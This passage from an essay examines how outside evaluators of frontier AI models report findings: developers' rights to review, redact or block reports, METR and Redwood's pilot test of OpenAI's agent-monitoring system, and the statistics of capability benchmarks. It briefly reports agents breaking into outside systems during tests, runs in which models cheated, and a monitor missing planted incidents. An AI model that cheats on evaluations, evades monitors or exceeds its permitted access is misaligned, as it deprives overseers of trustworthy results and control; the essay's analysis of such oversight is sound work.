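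One objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. The proposal covers only good-faith research, but a developer may find it hard to tell whether someone trying to get its model to explain how to make a weapon is acting in good faith. The developer could ask testers to register in advance and report what they find, but it would need clear limits on its reasons for turning people away. Otherwise, it would again be choosing its own evaluators.

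A safe harbor also wouldn't let researchers turn off the filters, read the raw reasoning or test a model before its release. It couldn't waive other people's rights either. If a researcher's agent broke into an outside company's computers during a test, as agents did in AISI's and OpenAI's own evaluations, the developer's promise would be no defence against that company's legal claims.

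## The evaluated company as first reader

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access to its model usually have to show the developer their report before publishing it, though those who test through an ordinary account don't. The developer supplied part of the evidence, is the only reader that can fix the faults the report describes, and can often limit what other readers see.

A report has to be specific to help engineers repair something. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its reports typically describe the impact, list the affected versions and explain how to reproduce the problem, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). A private report on an AI company needs much the same content. The evaluator can leave out most of the background, because the company knows its own systems. The evaluator can also assume conditions that no customer would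 encounter, such as an AI agent that already runs on the company's machines.

A private report written for the company's engineers is a poor guide to overall risk. If an evaluator tries 50 ways to get past a safeguard and 3 of them work, the engineers need 3 detailed descriptions and perhaps a sentence about the other 47. A regulator who read that report could easily think the safeguard was worthless.

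Outside findings can also change how a company measures risk. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models with public weights, it trained them further to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with them. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers' recommendations changed the process. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is the company's own account, but public summaries seldom include even this much about how a company responded to advice.

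### Correcting, redacting, approving and stopping

Agreements between developers and evaluators often use the word "review", which can refer to at least four rights. Suppose an evaluator has drafted two sentences about a company: "The monitor missed 12 of 200 planted incidents, all of them in the billing system. The company would probably not notice a patient intruder."

- With a right to correct facts, the company can point out that the monitor did flag two of the 12, an hour late. The evaluator checks this and decides whether to change the number.
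- With a right to redact confidential matter, the company can remove "all of them in the billing system", which would tell an intruder where to go.
- With a right to approve the text, the company can withhold its consent until "would probably not notice" becomes "might not always notice".
- With a right to stop publication, the company can make sure that nobody outside reads either sentence.

In practice, a company's rights to redact, approve and correct a report overlap. A company that may redact anything non-public could remove almost all of a report about an unreleased model. A right of approval includes a veto, since the company can withhold approval indefinitely. Even a factual correction can turn into an argument about interpretation, such as whether flagging an incident an hour late counts as missing it.

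Developers had very different rules for publishing outside evaluations when the Future of Life Institute compared them at the end of 2025. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction. Z.ai said that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released. Google DeepMind didn't name its outside testers. Its own staff wrote the reports after receiving the testers' analyses and data, so there may be no outsider's text to redact.

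A company's formal rights are also a poor guide to how much it influenced a report. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, yet METR says the review didn't change the report's conclusions, takeaways or tone. OpenAI had a right to redact the report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood edited that report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback, according to The Indian Express. Some of those edits probably made the report better. But a reader who knew only the contracts would have guessed that OpenAI had more effect on the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

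### METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators who tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025 worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gives METR's GPT-5 report as an example. METR published its full report. Evaluators who ran their own tests on the released model didn't need approval, according to the Future of Life Institute.

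OpenAI had the final say over what went into the system card. It wrote its own summary of the evaluators' findings and showed it to them before release, so here the evaluators were the ones with a right to correct factual errors.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 restrict evaluators more than the word "review" suggests. They treat as confidential everything that a non-public model produces, along with the evaluator's own work based on that output. Each version of a model counts as non-public until OpenAI releases that version. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5, so under such a contract their results on those checkpoints could have remained confidential even after GPT-5 was released. Under one excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

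Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by it would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what power OpenAI had over the report. The excerpts are only illustrative, so METR's contract may have differed.

The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 were similar, but METR disclosed them in its report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would only check for confidential information and intellectual property. METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

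That warning seems right, because the understanding had not been tested in a hard case. METR's verdict was reassuring, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to object. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion, OpenAI might have been able to block it, because METR relied partly on non-public scores from OpenAI, though nobody knows whether OpenAI would have done so.

### The pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

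They found weaknesses and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. On 22 October, 72 days after the pilot ended, they published a broad summary. They had agreed in advance that the public would get only a summary and that OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything.

The evaluators had no right to disclose redactions, which matters more than the difference in length. An honest summary of 61 pages can be short and still give the right impression. But if OpenAI had removed an important paragraph, the evaluators couldn't have told readers. There is no evidence that it did, but readers have no way to find out.

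OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators said they had not verified this. Someone reading the summary quickly could easily think that outsiders had confirmed the fixes, when they had only found the problems. OpenAI's assurance also doesn't cover weaknesses outside its production safeguards.

The two researchers tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, so the private report described an old version by the time the public summary appeared. This is a minor problem for OpenAI's engineers, who know what they have changed, but other readers can't tell how much of the summary still applies.

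According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, METR and Redwood explained that the pilot was meant to show how outsiders could work with deep access to a company's infrastructure, not to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system. It seems to have succeeded, and OpenAI learned about weaknesses it could repair. The public learned much less, and the evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

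### The dispute of October 2026

By the time that summary came out, the companies and the evaluators were already arguing about who should control publication. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published on 22 September also gave developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

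According to an Indian Express article citing two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

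Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship.

OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

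These answers contradict the anonymous account less than they seem to. Anthropic's "not all" leaves room for some, and the company openly kept a right of approval over new firms. A reasonable argument for this is that a new evaluator is more likely to misread the evidence or accidentally reveal a secret. But the rights to correct facts and to redact would deal with both problems. A right of approval goes further, and it applies to the evaluators who have had the least time to become friendly with the company.

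OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't match two of its arrangements from that summer. It had required approval of METR's text in June, and the evaluators in the July pilot could not independently disclose redactions. Perhaps the policy had changed by October. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which is stricter than either company's answer might suggest.

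More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter in September calling for minimum conditions for outside evaluation: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation is easy to overlook, because a company can pressure an evaluator without using any right in the contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

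### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, its word for evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, using what employees say, and allowing a period for responsible disclosure before publication. All four assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to NPR, but what the public will be able to read still differs a good deal:

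| Assessor | What it examines | What the public can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, each including the questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Findings about that run; a second assessment, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
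| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks, and a longer assessment is intended for early 2027. The blogger thezvi notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

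The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess those conclusions. It can also describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

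The rule about unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce. Nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to give for a redaction if it wants one. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions is probably the better protection, because it doesn't depend on proving OpenAI's motive.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo altogether, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. This differs from redaction because Apollo can only guess whether a file it never saw mattered, whereas it has read any redacted passage and can judge its importance.

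Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo could look for the test in OpenAI's records and, if it wasn't there, report that the team had not run it. But the records might not give the reason, so Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the part about the deadline before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but presumably not what the engineer had said.

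There is a good case for a rule like this, because employees can be wrong, particularly about other teams' work, and a statement the company has formally committed itself to is stronger evidence than a remark over lunch. But the rule also means that Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, and Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with anyone else. With a short list of approved names, a manager could often work out who had made a particular remark. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

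According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't say whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from talking. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why those negotiations were happening at all, given what Sam Altman had already promised in public.

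Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. Different access is reasonable when the assessors study different things, but there seems to be less reason to vary their right to explain redactions. OpenAI could extend Apollo's terms on redactions to the other three assessors without showing anyone more files.

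### How much secrecy is justified?

Developers have secrets worth protecting. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and an evaluator who moves between companies might accidentally pass something on. But evaluators often need the same information to judge the risk, as METR did in its study of how fast Anthropic was accelerating.

Security is probably the strongest argument for confidentiality. A published description of an unrepaired weakness helps anyone who wants to exploit it. A detailed account of what a monitoring system for AI agents misses could also reach the agents it is supposed to watch, because some agents can search the internet and developers train new models on text from it.

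But this argument weakens once the company has fixed the problem. In ordinary computer security, people who report a flaw usually keep it private for a limited time. Under OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, outsiders who find flaws in the company's own systems keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Counted from the last day of the July pilot, the same target would have fallen on 9 November. A monitoring system may take longer to repair than a website, so 90 days might be too short, but a later date would still be better than none.

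Under its rules for flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI tells the maker privately first and usually waits for consent before going public. But it reserves the right to share information without consent in certain circumstances, possibly with the public. METR and Redwood had no comparable freedom in the pilot.

Confidentiality also makes companies more candid. METR argues that developers should be able to share specific technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and that it is reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. An evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would probably receive only what the company was willing to publish. Much of the best evidence in recent reports, including the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, came from companies that could limit what the public saw.

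Private reports can also lead to faster repairs, since the evaluator doesn't have to spend weeks negotiating the wording before telling the engineers. This is a reason to deliver the private version first, but not to withhold the public one afterwards. A company that expects publication has more reason to finish the repairs, and publication lets outsiders ask whether anyone has checked the repairs.

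Other developers may have the same weaknesses but can't learn about them from a report they haven't read. An evaluator that works with several companies, as METR does, can share general lessons among them. Barring evaluators from working with two companies at once might protect some trade secrets, but it would also slow the spread of safety knowledge, which is one reason to be wary of such a rule.

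Companies have a good case for withholding technical details, at least for a time, but a much weaker one for controlling an evaluator's conclusions. Their weakest case is for hiding that something has been removed. Letting the evaluator say "we had to leave out some of our evidence for this" probably wouldn't reveal a trade secret. It might embarrass the company, but developers say that embarrassment isn't a ground for redaction.

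### Reading a statement about redactions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a "redaction summary statement". In it, METR states that no company redacted information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes a redaction.

The companies may still have removed a good deal that METR considered unimportant. The report may also note important redactions later, which a reader who stops at the opening statement could miss. Readers also can't tell from the statement which of the four companies asked for the most redactions.

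"Important to our conclusions" means important to METR's conclusions about agents inside all four companies. A reader with a different question, such as a customer choosing between Google and Meta, might badly want a passage that made no difference to METR's assessment of the industry.

The statement also does not cover information that METR never received, or anything METR left out before the companies asked. Evaluators who know what a company will object to may never write it down, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted feeling similar pressure.

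Even so, the statement is valuable because, like the one in the Hugging Face report, it is specific enough that a later leak or court case could prove it false. A general assurance that "the company reviewed this report for confidentiality" is too vague to check in this way.

If the contract lets the evaluator disclose redactions and the evaluator usually does, a report that doesn't mention any suggests that there were none that mattered. The omission is not evidence either way when the contract doesn't allow disclosure, as in the July pilot.

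## Writing for researchers

Other researchers may want to repeat a report's tests, reuse its methods or check it for mistakes. They need far more detail than most readers do, including the settings, the failed runs and the statistics.

Repeating a test requires the same model, and developers replace their models often. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue for stable access, which lets evaluators keep using a version after its developer has replaced it. Researchers also need the original prompts, tools and settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that evaluators often don't fully document these, and that small differences, even in the timing of requests to the model, can change the results substantially.

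Researchers can build on published work, as they have with The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses the data from AISI's runs to study how performance grows with the number of tokens. This is possible because the data show when each run reached each of nine milestones. *RangeFactory* (2026), which cites AISI's study, describes a system that automatically joins small security exercises into larger networks. The system has produced 1,148 test networks, whereas AISI had two in May 2026.

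Readers can look for mistakes in METR's time horizons because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used this data to show that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours. The leading models' time horizons were in that range in 2025, so those few tasks had a large influence on the results.

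### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a report should contain, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but most of it would apply to other dangers. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3).** Which danger and which ability the test concerns; what scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability; an example question with an answer.
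- **Construction and grading (9).** The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people grade the answers, who they are, how they grade and how well they agree. If a model does the grading, which model, how it grades, and whether anyone checked its grades against another grader's.
- **Elicitation (3),** meaning the effort to get the model's best performance. The exact version; which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to get past them; the prompts, tools and limits on time or tokens.
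- **Performance (3).** The average or best score; the uncertainty and the number of runs; the results under other conditions, such as with extra tools.
- **Baseline (5).** If people took the test too, how many, with what qualifications, how they scored, and what time and resources they had. If nobody did, the reason, and what readers should compare the score with instead.
- **Interpretation (5).** The conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; how the model might perform in a few months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements.

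A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it meets only the stated minimum for that criterion. The information has to be in the report itself. If a developer uses a published benchmark and leaves out the human scores, it gets no credit for them, even if they appear in the original paper.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than the standard's 28, presumably because some are alternatives, such as human and automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, but no report met the other seven. The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for any single test. OpenAI's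 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind's never met more than 5 of 19.

None of the three reports gave an example question. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for a plan. None of the reports fully described its elicitation or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious, because a developer that doesn't commit to a threshold beforehand can find a reassuring explanation for almost any score. It is also one of the easiest to fix, since stating a threshold seldom reveals anything dangerous.

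All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

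The choice of version mattered even more for o3. When OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. Under that rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI mentioned the format in its report, but someone who read only the scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

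These findings are more than a year old and cover three companies that were among the most open at the time. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, also found large gaps. It collected about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous abilities. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties did better but still recorded only 16.6% of these settings, while the developers recorded none.

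In the study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences may come from mistakes and others from different settings, but so many settings are unreported that readers often can't tell which.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers runs that the evaluator excluded. This gap matters more when testing an AI agent that works for hours and may crash or cheat than when testing a model on a list of questions. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to over 270, differed only in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. Evaluators of agents should therefore add a line to the checklist giving the number of runs they started, the number they counted and what happened to the rest.

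### Three runs out of ten, then six

The Last Ones is a 32-step test in which an AI agent has to go from first exploring a company's network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10.

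Ten runs per checkpoint are very few, so this apparently big improvement could be due to chance. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a range for the true success rate from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the later one. These intervals overlap a good deal, but that doesn't prove the two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

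The counts alone therefore don't establish whether the model improved or stayed the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

Suppose AISI had left out the counts. Readers would have drawn very different conclusions depending on what it wrote instead:

| Wording for April and May | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| "Solved" and "solved" | Nothing changed |
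| "30%" and "60%" | The success rate doubled |
| "3 of 10" and "6 of 10" | The model may have improved, but there were too few runs to be sure |

Results of 30% and 60% would be strong evidence if each came from 1,000 runs, since the intervals would then be about 27% to 33% and about 57% to 63%. A reader who sees only "30%" can't tell whether it came from ten runs or a thousand.

The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint had never finished it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports this milestone in its headline and the 3 out of 10 in its text. The headline is correct, but "clear all" would also be correct for a model that finished every run.

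A run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures, although the first came much closer to taking over the network. AISI therefore also reported that the April checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Researchers can learn more from these averages than from the number of finished runs, but ten runs of 32 steps are not 320 independent tests, because an agent that gets stuck at step 12 may never have a chance to try step 13.

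It also matters that AISI said it had tested a newer checkpoint. If both posts had mentioned only "Claude Mythos Preview", a reader could have combined the results into 9 of 20, a rate that describes neither version. But "a newer checkpoint" is too vague for anyone who wants to request the same one. STREAM's sample text gives each version a date and time.

In the May post, AISI also explained precisely what one of its time horizons means. On tasks like AISI's own, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be expected to solve four out of five that would take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI also recalculated its trend with each model left out in turn. Before Mythos Preview, horizons had doubled every 4.7 months, and this estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. Researchers can see from this that no single model among those AISI included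 is responsible for the trend.

### METR's note on its own mistake

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published on 20 March 2026, is a note for readers who want to check METR's statistics. It explains an error that had inflated the time horizons of recent models, then looks for other choices that might have distorted the results.

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's estimated chance of success is

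p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so it has a large effect on the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1. If β is 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

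METR's calculation had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours that could have corrected this. METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR could have stopped there, but the note goes on to examine other sources of uncertainty:

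| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | Lower for most recent models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | Perhaps 20% higher, but anything from 0 to 50% is possible |

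Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. As a check, METR changed the data so that the model passed all of them, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance lowered the score because the curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten it a lot. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

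The human times are another weak point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. According to the March note, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. Estimates for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high, since some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated.

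The note includes a slightly awkward finding for METR. When METR tested the different curves on tasks it had left out of the fitting, the best predictions came from a version it doesn't use, which gives every model the same slope. Few organisations would volunteer this, and it gives other researchers a starting point for improving the method.

METR concludes that reasonable alternatives generally stay within its published confidence intervals, but this is weak reassurance because the intervals are very wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* objects that the intervals overlap substantially even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon of recent models. Using only private tasks and correcting errors in the human times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's standard curve from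 12 hours to about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against putting much weight on the lower figure, but 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low, which readers can't tell from an interval.

Outsiders have done similar work. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's public data. A statistician who does some work with METR replied that he had built a similar model and agreed with the post's treatment of the 80% horizon. The discussion also showed that METR's public file has only one data point per task.

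METR told other readers much less. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which reviews its work for a general audience, lists "a modelling error correction" among its recent publications. That is reasonable for readers who have no use for details such as β, but anyone who has quoted an old time horizon needs to know that the number has gone down.

### What evaluators can't publish

Some details that researchers need would also help an attacker. A full set of questions and correct answers from a test on biological weapons could help someone trying to make such a weapon, and so could a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. A transcript of a successful attack on a simulated network could also be useful to an attacker if that network closely resembles a real one.

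Evaluators can often remove the dangerous details from a test question and its answer and keep most of what a researcher needs. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example question that asks for a detailed laboratory protocol, with the name of the pathogen and the characteristic to be changed blacked out. The sample answer shows only how many steps were removed and roughly how many words they took. McCaslin and colleagues also state that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. Readers learn that the test requires a long technical procedure rather than a few facts, without learning the procedure itself.

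Harmless questions can also be worth keeping secret, because a model that has seen them in training may score higher without being more capable. Publishing one example does little harm, but releasing the whole set could ruin the test. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. *How to game the METR plot* argues that even the published list of topics makes the test easy to game, because a developer could train its model on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

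Opus 4.6's results show how hard it is to tell whether a model has learned the answers to public tasks. Its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, as would be expected if it had learned the answers. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the relevant tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from five public research tasks, of a kind that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR therefore thinks the scores are probably legitimate. METR was able to notice and investigate the difference because it had both public and private tasks.

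### Partial remedies

If an evaluator has to withhold something, it can ask an independent body to read the withheld material and vouch for it. STREAM gives full credit for this in certain cases, if the report includes the body's statement. A government institute might confirm, for example, that the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. But other researchers still can't catch a mistake that the institute missed.

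An evaluator can let more people examine its evidence by putting the full questions, transcripts and settings in a separate, restricted appendix that approved researchers read under confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues point to methods from other industries, such as document rooms on the company's premises and accounts that expire automatically. The appendix is most useful if its readers can publish their verdict, even an unfavourable one.

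*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tie the strength of a safety claim to how well others can check it. Researchers could make a claim at full strength if they published everything needed to repeat the test. They would have to qualify the claim if only a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine the evidence. If nobody outside could examine it, they could mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

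The principle is sound, and a third-party evaluator could adopt it without waiting for a conference to require it. The conference rule would not reach the many evaluators who publish on their own websites and never submit a paper. The rule also treats warnings and reassurances alike. Suppose an evaluator has found that a model can help an amateur make a weapon but can't safely show anyone the evidence. Its claim that the model has crossed a threshold would lose as much force as a developer's unsupported claim that its model is safe. Wrongly ignoring the warning could do far more harm than wrongly ignoring the reassurance, so a reader might reasonably demand less evidence for the warning.

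Outside replication is the best check, but developers rarely promise it. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% on this criterion, because OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only when it thinks a deployment needs deeper testing. Replication can reveal what a developer's test misses, as when SecureBio retested o3 with its own scoring rule and found a nine-point improvement over o1 where OpenAI's test had shown none.

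A second team can also write new questions to the same specification and keep them private. If a model scores 80% on the old set and 78% on the new one, the old questions probably haven't leaked and the result doesn't depend on the particular questions the first team chose. If it scores 80% on the old set and 50% on the new one, either the old questions have leaked or the new ones are harder. Testing human experts who have seen neither set would help to show which, since they should also score lower on the new set if it is harder.

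## Writing for policy staff and regulators

Policy staff seldom rerun tests or read transcripts. They read a report to help a minister, committee or agency make a decision, often within days. They need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold that matters, how sure the evaluator is, what the result means for the decision, and how long the finding will hold. Researchers can treat a result as a record of one version of one model, but a rule based on it may stay in force for years.

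An official can't tell from a score alone whether a model has crossed such a threshold. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in The Last Ones, a simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished in one of ten runs. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders. An official could reasonably warn small hospitals on this basis, but not conclude that K3 could break into a bank with a security team.

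The institutes published this a week after Moonshot launched K3, and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. They had run only a few tests and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a rough answer before the release may be more useful to an official than a better one afterwards, even if a researcher might have preferred to wait for more evidence.

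Officials also need different assumptions, because they ask what could happen to a country, often in the worst case, rather than what a typical customer will experience. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model with public weights, addresses this by testing the leading American models in two settings. CAISI turned their outer filters off to measure ability, and on, as the public would have them, to measure safeguards. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters throughout, since that is what people get when they run the model on their own servers. Those people can also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats the model's safeguard results as showing only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts. The chapters on ability are therefore the most relevant to an official worried about a hostile state.

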